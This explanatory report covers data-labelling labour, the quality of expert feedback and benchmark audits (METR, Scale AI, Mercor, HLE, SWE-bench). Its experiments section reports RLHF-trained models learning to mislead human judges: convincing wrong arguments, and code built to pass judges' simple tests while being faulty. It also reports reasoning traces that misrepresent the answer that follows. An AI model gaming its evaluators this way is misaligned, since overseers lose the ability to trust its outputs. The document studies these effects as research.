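People also use chatbots for reasons other than time pressure. In a paid study by the evaluation group METR, many experienced programmers were reluctant to work without AI, even on tasks they chose themselves. The study is also one of the few cases in which recruiters publicly explained why some experts refused.

METR wanted to measure how much AI tools speed up work on open-source software. Programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. It paid them $150 an hour in the first study, in early 2025, and $50 an hour in the second, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

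METR (2026) reports that recruiting and keeping people became harder. More programmers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks METR didn't allow AI for.

METR lowered the pay while AI tools were improving, so either change could have caused the drop in interest. Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes the drop mainly to programmers' higher expectations of AI and thinks the lower pay probably contributed. The tasks that programmers withheld support this view, because low pay alone would have given them little reason to submit some tasks and hold back the ones on which AI would help most.

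Still, the two causes are hard to separate completely, because higher pay can make up for disliking a task. One programmer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. Suppose he would use AI for such a task if allowed, and there is an even chance that METR will forbid it.

- On average, he spends 9 extra hours, which is half of 18.
- At $50 an hour, METR pays him $100 or $1,000, or $550 on average. That is about $61 for each extra hour.
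- At $150 an hour, the average is $1,650, or about $183 for each extra hour.

If a programmer values his free time at $100 an hour, he will submit the task at $150 an hour and withhold it at $50, though his dislike of working without AI is the same. METR could separate the effect of pay from the effect of this dislike by randomly offering some programmers $50 an hour and others $150, under the same rules. It says it may pay higher rates in future experiments.

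The missing people and tasks made the study's results less reliable. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both results were also consistent with no effect. It believes the true gain was probably larger, because the programmers who expected the most from AI were the most likely to stay out of the study.

Data vendors may face a similar difficulty because they forbid experts to use AI at all. A software engineer who uses it all day may find checking code without it slow and tedious, and ask for more money or break the rule. This is only a plausible extension of METR's finding, since its participants were writing software, not judging a model's output. If it holds, the ban on AI keeps some experts away, regardless of the hours or the reviewers.

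### Lawsuits over pay and employment status

Several vendors treat workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid rest breaks in California. State law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing the same kind of work.

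Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI contractor, sued the company in December 2024, alleging that it had promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of that. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, his complaint also described software that took screenshots of workers' computers, and pay cuts for tasks that ran over the company's time estimates. Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court has preliminarily approved the settlement. It covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026.

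The settlement doesn't establish that McKinney's claims were true or that such workers are employees. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in similar cases, thinks Scale AI would have struggled to pass California's test. The company may also have settled to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

Federal officials have been less active. The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale AI in May 2025, the same day another former worker sued the company for alleged wage theft, according to Gazetteer SF.

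Mercor faces similar claims. Dzieza counted three class actions in the six months before his article appeared in March 2026, all accusing the company of controlling its contractors as if they were employees. According to one suit, a man accepted a project without knowing he would have to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and risked losing access to work if he stopped.

A ruling that these workers are employees would help the lowest-paid most, because a minimum wage makes no difference to a dermatologist on $250 an hour. But if vendors had to pay people for waiting and training, they would have a reason to recruit fewer people and give each one steadier work, which might attract busy professionals too. Vendors could also respond by recruiting elsewhere. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, told Dzieza that data workers are easier to replace than Uber drivers, who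 have to be in the city where they work.

### The Mercor data breach

In March 2026, hackers obtained data from Mercor by exploiting LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI models. HR Dive reports that Mercor confirmed the breach and that, according to TechCrunch, the company was one of thousands affected. Several contractors filed class actions in a California federal court on 1 April, accusing Mercor of failing to protect their information. The breach affected more than 40,000 people, according to one suit described in ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*.

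By late April, Mercor faced at least seven suits over the data breach, according to Bindley (2026) in the Wall Street Journal. The data allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, a law firm that filed one of the cases, mentions reports that hackers took several terabytes. Some plaintiffs also allege that, before the breach, Mercor shared monitoring data with clients and used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor said it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" and will answer them in court. Meta paused its work with the company.

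For a doctor or lawyer, a leaked screenshot could be worse than a leaked address, because the monitoring software may capture a patient's record or a client's contract that is open on the same computer. They could use a separate computer, or decide that a few hours of extra work are not worth the risk.

The breach did not visibly reduce the number of people willing to work for Mercor, whose daily payouts doubled between January and the summer. Some specialists could still have left, since losing a few hundred physicians would make little difference to total payouts.

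### Why people stay, and who decides when they leave

Some people like the work and earn good money from it. Dzieza met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month, and Katya said her first project was "like having a real job". People who joined Mercor early told him it paid better than other platforms and had human supervisors who answered questions.

Of the four freelance journalists who spoke to the Reuters Institute, two earned more from AI training than from journalism and valued the steady income, while the other two said journalism usually paid better. One of those two, Bisma Farooq in India, stopped taking tasks because she found the competition for them exhausting and the work uncreative. Higher pay might have kept her, but pay wasn't her only objection.

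Many people value being able to work from home. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 34% of respondents said they had a disability, and some of those interviewed could not easily have commuted. Others were looking after children. A retired cardiologist with a bad back might accept lower pay for work she can do at home. Flexible hours attract such people, but a project loses some of that appeal if it expects them to answer messages at any hour.

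The accounts of rushed and rejected work come mostly from people who earn far less than a dermatologist. Dzieza follows writers, a television producer and an illustrator most closely. The lawyers and scientists he interviewed also complained, mainly about inexperienced managers who gave contradictory instructions. A specialist on a small, well-paid project may have a much better experience and no reason to contact a journalist or a union.

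In many of these accounts, the vendor ended the work before the person chose to leave. Workers on Surge AI's platform call it "the dash of death" when they log in and find that their tasks have vanished without explanation. A man with a master's degree in divinity lost his job there this way and never learnt whether he had done anything wrong. The linguist who ran out of questions that the model would get wrong had been looking for another project for five months when he spoke to Dzieza. He found requests only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

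## Experiments: how expertise, time and pay change the quality of feedback

Workers' accounts describe how short time limits and falling pay affect the people who check AI output, but not how much worse the checking gets, because nobody compared the finished work with a correct answer. Experiments can measure this by giving the same task to different people, or by changing the time or pay, and counting mistakes.

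### Trained writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked two groups to compare pairs of short literary passages, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, both in the style of the same well-known author. One group was 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing, and the other was 516 college-educated readers from the platform Prolific. Neither group knew which passages came from AI.

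When the AI had only instructions and examples to work from, the groups reached opposite conclusions about quality. Going by the published odds ratios, the trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The trained writers also agreed with each other more, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. Training a model on the general readers' choices would move its prose away from what the trained writers thought was good.

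It's harder to say the general readers were wrong, since literary quality has no objectively correct answer. The trained writers had also written the human passages. They never judged their own, but they may have shared a taste with the writers they preferred. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI passages, the trained writers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

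*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) offers a reason for such differences. When explaining their choices, lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts discussed things like narrative voice and how a passage's imagery served its meaning. A lay reader who prefers the kinder apixaban answer is judging much as those lay judges did.

Self-reported expertise can be a poor guide to actual expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with such expertise scored 80.8%, even though English was not their first language. The researchers suspect that Prolific's description of the expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. A vendor that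 selects people by a box they ticked could likewise recruit people without the expertise it needs. The students may also have taken more care because they were working for local researchers.

A shortage of experts can affect even small studies. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared an expert with students, crowdworkers and a language model at identifying the opinions in a text, such as praise for a restaurant's food. The expert's labels were the best, but the expert had so little time that the researchers assigned them only part of the work. Using one expert also meant the researchers couldn't measure agreement between experts.

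### Three minutes to check an answer

An able reader may still miss errors without enough time to look for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people's judgements of a model before and after training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT.

Thirty-five freelancers from Upwork had three minutes to answer a question about a long passage. They chose between two answers and saw a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is usually a little shorter than a word), so reading one at a normal pace would take about 15 minutes. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs.

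| Task | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the correctness of the outputs, but judges approved more of them. The freelancers had an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Low pay is an unlikely explanation, since they received $3 for each correct decision and $1.50 for each wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

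The programming task shows how training can adapt a model to its judges' habits. Wen and colleagues had noticed that students usually tested programs on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. After training, some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. The code was also harder to read, which made students rely on their tests even more.

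The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* gives a different explanation, based on a partial rerun of the study. In the question task, the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The main model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

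They fixed these faults in the setting with the general reward model and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the information again, the model learned very little from training, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests on people or rerun the other two settings. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out on purpose, because real judges can't check everything either.

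The increases in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training teaches a model to mislead people. The error rates before training are more useful. People with three minutes for a 15-minute passage were wrong more than 40% of the time. In the rerun, training worked well when the reward model had the whole passage and achieved almost nothing when it didn't. A rater who has never heard of the apixaban rule is in much the same position as the reward model without the passage. Experts might have resisted the misleading arguments better, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare judges of different ability.

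### Predicting unsafe answers from a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person could in principle read it and stop a dangerous answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested this on models that had become more likely to help with harmful requests after extra training in mathematics and science. Seven computer science graduate students, who all worked with language models, read the reasoning in 60 cases and predicted whether the answer would be safe.

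Some of the students first received 100 examples that showed how each case had ended. They were right 76% of the time and the other students 78%, but with so few people the difference means little. Someone who always predicted "unsafe" could have scored about as well, because about three-quarters of the answers in some of the study's data were unsafe. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same 100 examples did better than the students on the study's main measure, using the model's internal activity rather than its words.

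The students struggled because the reasoning was often a bad guide to the answer. In one case, the reasoning described a request as illegal, but the answer gave instructions anyway. Some students looked for the word "illegal" or judged by the length of the reasoning, but neither consistently predicted the outcome. Students who had seen the examples also agreed with each other less.

Doing the task properly would be expensive. One student estimated that studying the 100 examples would take at least 12 hours, another said 20, and one thought careful work would need pay of at least $20 an hour. At that rate, paying one monitor to study the examples would cost $240 to $400, before any predictions were made. Higher pay might have persuaded the students to study the examples for longer, but the text would still have lacked information they needed.

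### Whether higher pay buys better judgements

In two early experiments on Mechanical Turk, people who were paid more per task completed more tasks, but the quality of their work was no higher. They also believed their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to try harder. A flat rate also gives people little reason to be careful, because they earn as much for a hurried task as for a good one.

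Paying for accuracy can work better, but only if more effort leads to better answers. For example, a proofreader will find more errors by reading a page twice. Rereading an answer won't help someone who doesn't know the apixaban rule, though a bonus might persuade them to look it up.

A developer that pays for accuracy has to measure it. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people from Prolific each made nine judgements. Two were hidden checks with known answers, and people earned a bonus if they got both right. Someone who is right 90% of the time would earn such a bonus 81% of the time, and someone who guesses would earn it 25% of the time. If the bonus were $10, the careful person would earn $5.60 more on average, which has to make up for the extra effort on all nine judgements.

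The researchers checked raters using only comparisons on which an existing reward model's confidence in the answer was above 90%. This made the checks trustworthy, but a developer mainly needs experts for questions whose answers it doesn't know. A rater who passed every check could still get such a question wrong, for example by choosing the wrong dose of apixaban.

The form of the bonus also affects how many checks a developer needs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated the gap between the best result a developer can get and the one it would get if it could see every annotator's quality directly. If pay rises steadily with the score on checked items, halving that gap takes about twice as many checks. With an all-or-nothing bonus, it takes nearly four times as many. This is a mathematical result that assumes annotators weigh money against effort, and it doesn't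 measure how much a bonus improves real work.

The journal *Critical Care Medicine* tested the effect of paying expert reviewers. For six months, it alternated between two weeks of offering them $250 per review and two weeks of offering nothing. According to CSPaper's *Would You Review More Papers for $250?*, 52.7% of those invited agreed to review when the journal offered money, and 47.8% when it didn't. With the offer, 49.8% completed a review, compared with 42.2% without it, and the paid reviews arrived about a day sooner. Journal Metrics reports that editors found no meaningful difference in quality.

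For every 100 invitations, the offer would produce 49.8 reviews and cost $12,450. The journal would have received 42.2 of those reviews without paying, so each additional review would cost about $1,640. A data vendor that has to raise everyone's pay to attract a few more experts also ends up paying more for work it would have gotten anyway.

More experts accepted when offered a modest payment, so the trial doesn't support the idea that such payments put them off. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a vendor raised its rate from $50 to $250 an hour, because academics review papers partly out of duty or for their reputation, and few people feel a duty to a vendor such as Mercor. The journal also paid the same amount for good and poor reviews, so the trial didn't test whether paying more for better reviews would improve their quality.

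### How wrong labels reach a reward model

Random and non-random label errors affect a reward model differently. Liu and colleagues describe a careless judgement as a coin flip. They cite research finding error rates above 20% in many sets of preference comparisons. If careful people never made mistakes, a 20% error rate would mean that 40% of the judgements were coin flips, because a coin flip is right half the time.

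Suppose careful physicians prefer the correct apixaban answer 90% of the time. Under the formula that turns preferences into scores, the reward model scores the correct answer 2.2 points higher than the incorrect one. If 40% of the judgements are coin flips, the correct answer wins only 74% of the comparisons and the difference falls to 1.0 points.

The correct answer still scores higher, but its smaller lead matters when other qualities also affect the score. People can judge tone at a glance, so even hurried raters may judge it reliably. If a kind tone adds 1.5 points, a curt correct answer beats a kind wrong one by 0.7 points when physicians take care. When 40% of judgements are coin flips, the kind wrong answer wins by about half a point. Random errors about the dose could then train the main model to favour tone over accuracy.

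More data can compensate for random errors. If 40% of judgements are coin flips, a developer needs nearly three times as many judgements to measure a close preference equally well. But more judgements don't help if the raters share a false belief. If 60% of them wrongly prefer the half dose because the patient is old, the reward model learns to score that answer 0.4 points higher, and more judgements from similar people only make that estimate more precise.

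Developers can also miss shared errors when they check their raters. Liu and colleagues propose testing whether an annotator is consistent, because comparing annotators with an expert works badly when tastes legitimately differ. Consistency is a good test of attention, but a careful annotator who mistakenly believes that everyone over 80 needs the half dose would pass it.

### How much one judgement is worth

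Information theory gives a rough way to compare a cheap judgement with an expensive one. A yes-or-no judgement that is always right provides one bit of information, and a coin flip provides none. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a judge who is right with probability p provides

1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. This gives about 0.07 bits for a judge who is right 65% of the time and 0.53 for one who is right 90% of the time. The better judge provides about eight times as much information, so an expert at $40 per judgement could be as good value as a non-expert at $5.

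The comparison works best when each judgement is about a different question, as in much of the data for a reward model. Votes on the same question partly repeat one another. Nine non-experts who are each right 65% of the time produce a correct majority only 83% of the time. It takes 17 of them to reach 90%, which would cost $85, compared with $40 for an expert. An expert is therefore better value for an answer key, where each answer has to be right.

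Even this calculation assumes that non-experts make their mistakes independently. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on 70% of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest because of a common misconception. Their average accuracy is still 65%.

| Number of votes | Correct majority if errors are independent | Correct majority with a shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
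| 9 | 83% | 72% |
| 17 | 90% | 71% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 70% |

When the non-experts share the misconception, adding votes makes the majority almost certain to be right on ordinary questions and almost certain to be wrong on the questions the misconception affects. No number of them could match the expert's 90%. Their close agreement could also make the developer more confident in the wrong answers.

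Real raters may share blind spots too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared communication experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The experts agreed with each other more closely than the crowdworkers agreed with the experts. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people showed only moderate empathy when asked to write a comforting message. Such people may also fail to recognise a better message when they read one, and averaging more of their ratings wouldn't correct this shared error. Some of the disagreement may instead come from carelessness, because crowdworkers tend not to read complex guidelines.

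Instructions can also cause shared errors. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* reports systematic misinterpretations and attributes them to ambiguous guidelines. Clearer guidelines may fix such errors much more cheaply than hiring experts would.

A developer could look for misconceptions that experts share by sampling questions on which they all agree and asking a specialist from a different background to check the answers against the original evidence. Checking only the questions on which experts disagree would miss these errors.

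### When experts disagree

Experts can disagree about the same work. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems. They trained together for 90 minutes and then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the replies, and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

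The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply was clear enough about the AI's limits. One wanted the AI to state that it was not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2, and an average of 3 would reflect neither opinion.

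Jafari and colleagues argue that larger groups can't resolve such disagreements. More psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still depend on which schools of thought the developer had hired from. By the standard formula, the average of nine psychiatrists would reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers commonly call excellent. The question about the AI's limits would need 32 psychiatrists to reach the same reliability.

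The low reliability also makes the psychiatrists seem to disagree more than they did. Their scores were typically about half a point from the average of the three on the five-point scale. If most replies are of similar quality, small differences of opinion can account for most of the variation in scores. Disagreement was only about 0.14 points greater for replies about suicide than for replies about attention-deficit disorder. Three people are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would differ.

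High pay doesn't remove disagreement either. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle both images and text, used experts hired through Surge AI at $250 an hour, and high agreement was still hard to achieve. The experts had instructions to look for omissions as well as errors, and to concentrate on major ones. The study had no lower-paid group for comparison, so agreement might have been even lower at $50.

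Narrower questions help with some disagreements. Experts in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed well on how much practical advice a reply gave (a typical agreement score of 0.77), but much less on whether it showed an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). A developer could decide that every reply about mental health must say that it comes from an AI. Almost anyone could then check this, and the psychiatrists could spend their time on the clinical advice. The psychiatrists might still disagree with the rule, but the developer would have made that choice openly instead of hiding it in an average.

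### How laboratory tasks differ from paid work

Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, so the experts and non-experts they compare always differ in other ways too. The students in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* weren't anonymous crowdworkers, and the trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had a connection to the texts. Such experts may look better than those a vendor would find through an advertisement. But a cardiologist who spends months on one project may become better at spotting a model's mistakes than a volunteer in a single session.

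Pay also receives less attention in research than it should. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on people making decisions with AI. Of these, 83 mentioned base pay, but researchers usually set the amount by rule of thumb and didn't explain it. Their results are hard to apply to a project that pays $40 or $300 an hour if nobody knows whether the participants thought their pay was fair.

Laboratory tasks tend to leave out the pressures that workers describe. The freelancers in Wen and colleagues' study had little time, but they were paid for every judgement, right or wrong. Some contractors, by contrast, lose all their pay when a task runs over its time limit, and some secretly ask a chatbot. Researchers also prefer questions with known answers so they can count mistakes, while vendors often hire experts because no answer key exists.

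A developer could run a more direct test on its own projects by offering some physicians $50 an hour and others $150 for the same questions, varying the time limit separately, and having a panel of specialists settle the correct answers. It should record who accepts as well as how many mistakes they make, since better pay might work mainly by attracting more careful people. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% would take about 900 independent judgements at each pay rate. If each took 15 minutes, the physicians would be paid about $45,000 in total. The panel would add to the cost, as would the extra judgements needed because answers from the same physician tend to be correlated, but the total would still be small for an industry that spends billions of dollars a year on human data.

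## Audits: errors and gaps in tests built with scarce expert time

Experimenters who count people's mistakes and developers who test models both need correct answers to compare against. One expert usually provides those answers, and a second may review them. In an audit, more experts recheck a finished test, often with more time than the first ones had. Audits can show how many errors the original checks missed, but they are worse at showing why.

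### How Humanity's Last Exam got its questions

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in 2025. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred academic subjects, and each has a short or multiple-choice answer that is easy to mark automatically. To attract experts, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*) offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, from a prize fund of $500,000. Anyone whose question made it into the test could also become a co-author of the paper.

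*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed, so there was no general shortage of experts willing to write questions. The prizes alone can't explain why so many took part. About 13,000 questions reached the reviewers, so the prize fund amounted to $38 per question, and someone who spent five hours on each would have averaged less than $8 an hour. Authorship was probably the bigger attraction for many.

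Much less time went into checking. In a first round, one to three people with graduate degrees in the field reviewed each question and suggested improvements. In a second, organisers and reviewers approved the best ones. Phan and colleagues expected a review to take three to five minutes, and reviewers didn't have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five. That is enough time to notice that a question is vague, but seldom enough to redo a graduate-level calculation.

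The organisers could have saved the thorough checks for the 2,500 finalist questions. At $100 an hour, an hour on each would have cost $250,000, half the prize fund. An hour would not have settled every question, but the comparison suggests that the organisers' procedure limited checking time more than a lack of experts did.

### A filter that favoured wrong answers

Before a question reached a reviewer, several leading models had to fail it. This kept easy questions out, but it also favoured questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose a physician submits the first apixaban question and mistakenly gives the half dose as the answer. A model that applies the dosing rule correctly answers with the full dose, the system marks that answer wrong, and the question goes to a reviewer. If the physician had given the correct answer, the model would have matched it and the system would have rejected the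 question as too easy.

Keeping only the questions that models fail can turn a small error rate among question writers into a large one. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write such a question, and about 13,000 succeeded. If each attempt were a separate question, one in 20 had a wrong answer key, and the models failed all 3,500 of those, then 27% of the questions sent to reviewers would have wrong keys. The true figures are unknown, and some attempts were probably new versions of an earlier question. But questions that pass a filter like this need unusually careful checking, and five minutes is not much time for that.

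### FutureHouse's audit and the makers' reply

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the 321 questions without images. FutureHouse checked the official answers using independent experts and Crow, an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that AI models had to fail a question for it to be included.

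FutureHouse then released "HLE Bio/Chem Gold", a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

An answer that contradicts a published paper may still be correct, because the paper could be mistaken or out of date. HLE also accepted questions based on unpublished research, and a literature search can't confirm the answers to those.

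Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, reporting that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the test and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. Several reviewers checked each question for the second figure. If one reviewer's objection had been enough to count, that figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts have to object before an answer counts as wrong. Suppose three experts independently check a correct answer and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. At least one will object 27% of the time, but a majority will do so only about 3% of the time, so a single-objection rule can greatly overstate the number of errors. A majority rule can miss real errors, because two physicians who don't know that the halving rule for apixaban doesn't apply to blood clots in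 the leg can outvote the one who does.

Even the lowest estimate, 15.4%, would mean about 385 disputed answers. Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the test they would update as people reported problems.

### Alibaba's corrected version

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest correction, came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged whether each question, answer and explanation was sound. Several AI models then attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions without changes.

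Two independent teams proposed corrections for questions that seemed repairable, and Alibaba's experts chose between or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in a separate "uncertain" group, with a note on what kind of specialist could settle each one.

Many of the revised questions in the other 73% of the test had a correct answer but a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. Among the questions that failed the first check, 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers were wrong.

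Some of these errors were basic. One medical question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, and the official answer put the damage in the wrong part of the brain. In a mathematics question, the official formula failed on a few small cases. A specialist with half an hour could probably have caught either error, so a lack of checking time is a more convincing explanation for these errors than a lack of experts.

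The uncertain group is better evidence of a shortage, but only in some subjects. Alibaba chose to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so most of the doubtful humanities questions stayed uncertain. But about two-thirds of the physics questions that failed the first check also stayed uncertain, even though Alibaba covered that field. This fits Wang and colleagues' difficulty finding physicists for ProfBench, although the questions may have been harder to settle.

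Zhai and colleagues also tested some of the best models of early 2026 on both versions. The table gives the models' scores on the questions without images.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
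| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions where Alibaba changed the question itself or its answer. Their share of the test can be estimated from the scores, because a model should do about equally well on the unchanged questions in both versions. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points overall and 38 on the changed questions, so these must have made up about 26% of the test. Some changes only fixed notation, so fewer than 26% of the answers were wrong.

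The corrected questions also look easier than the rest. Grok answered 43% of them correctly, but its overall score implies only about 24% on the unchanged ones. The original filter could explain this, because an easy question with a wrong answer key would have passed the model screening as readily as a hard one.

Alibaba's experts saw answers from AI models while making the repairs, which could also explain the higher scores. If the experts sometimes deferred to a model that was confident but wrong, the new key would raise models' scores without being more accurate. Alibaba also has an interest in the results because it develops the Qwen models, although Qwen3-Max gained no more than most of its rivals. A fresh group of specialists could test for deference by checking a sample of the repairs without seeing any model's answer.

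### OpenAI's audits of two programming tests

Automatic checks can be wrong too. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix a bug in a real program from a written description, and the fix has to pass automatic tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created it in 2024 from 1,699 problems in an earlier test. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82.

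More than half of these had tests that were too strict. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One set of tests covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the test's problems or solutions during training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and official fix when given only its identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

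The replacement had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole test was broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test.

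A shortage of programmers probably didn't cause the flaws in these tests, since OpenAI found enough programmers to review 1,699 problems three times, and later to review 138 problems at least six times. The flaws arose because the makers of the benchmarks reused existing tests to judge every possible solution. Programmers had written those tests to check one particular change to a project, often after a long discussion with colleagues. Reusing them saved the expense of writing new tests, but reviewers then had to imagine all the reasonable fixes that a test might reject. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tests specifically for AI models, which costs more.

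The two audits also focused on tasks that models had failed or the filter had flagged. That is a sensible use of expert time, but it can miss errors that make models look better than they are, because nothing draws attention to an incomplete fix that passes a weak test. In the second audit, the engineers said that tests that checked too little were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

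### What wrong answer keys do to scores

A model that always gives the right answer loses a point wherever the key is wrong. More generally, its score is

(1 − e) × a + e × m

where e is the share of keys that are wrong, a is the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m is how often it gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key. If a fifth of the keys are wrong and a perfect model never matches them, it scores 80%.

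A worse model can score higher. Suppose another model gets 90% of the sound questions right but repeats the question writers' errors on half the questions with wrong answer keys. It scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. On a medical test, a model that applies an outdated dosing rule could outscore one that applies the current rule if the physicians who wrote the answer keys had also learnt the outdated rule.

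SWE-bench Verified was close to this point by early 2026. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible and the other 418 were sound, the highest honest score would have been 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, leaving only about 13 more problems to solve. Any further gain might have come from better programming or from remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that the tests required but the problem description left out, and correctly guessed which software version had introduced it.

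The ceiling is only approximate, because models can pass some "broken" tasks, meaning tasks whose results can't be trusted. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, although about 30% were broken. Some broken tasks accept incomplete work, and a model can sometimes guess what an unfair test requires.

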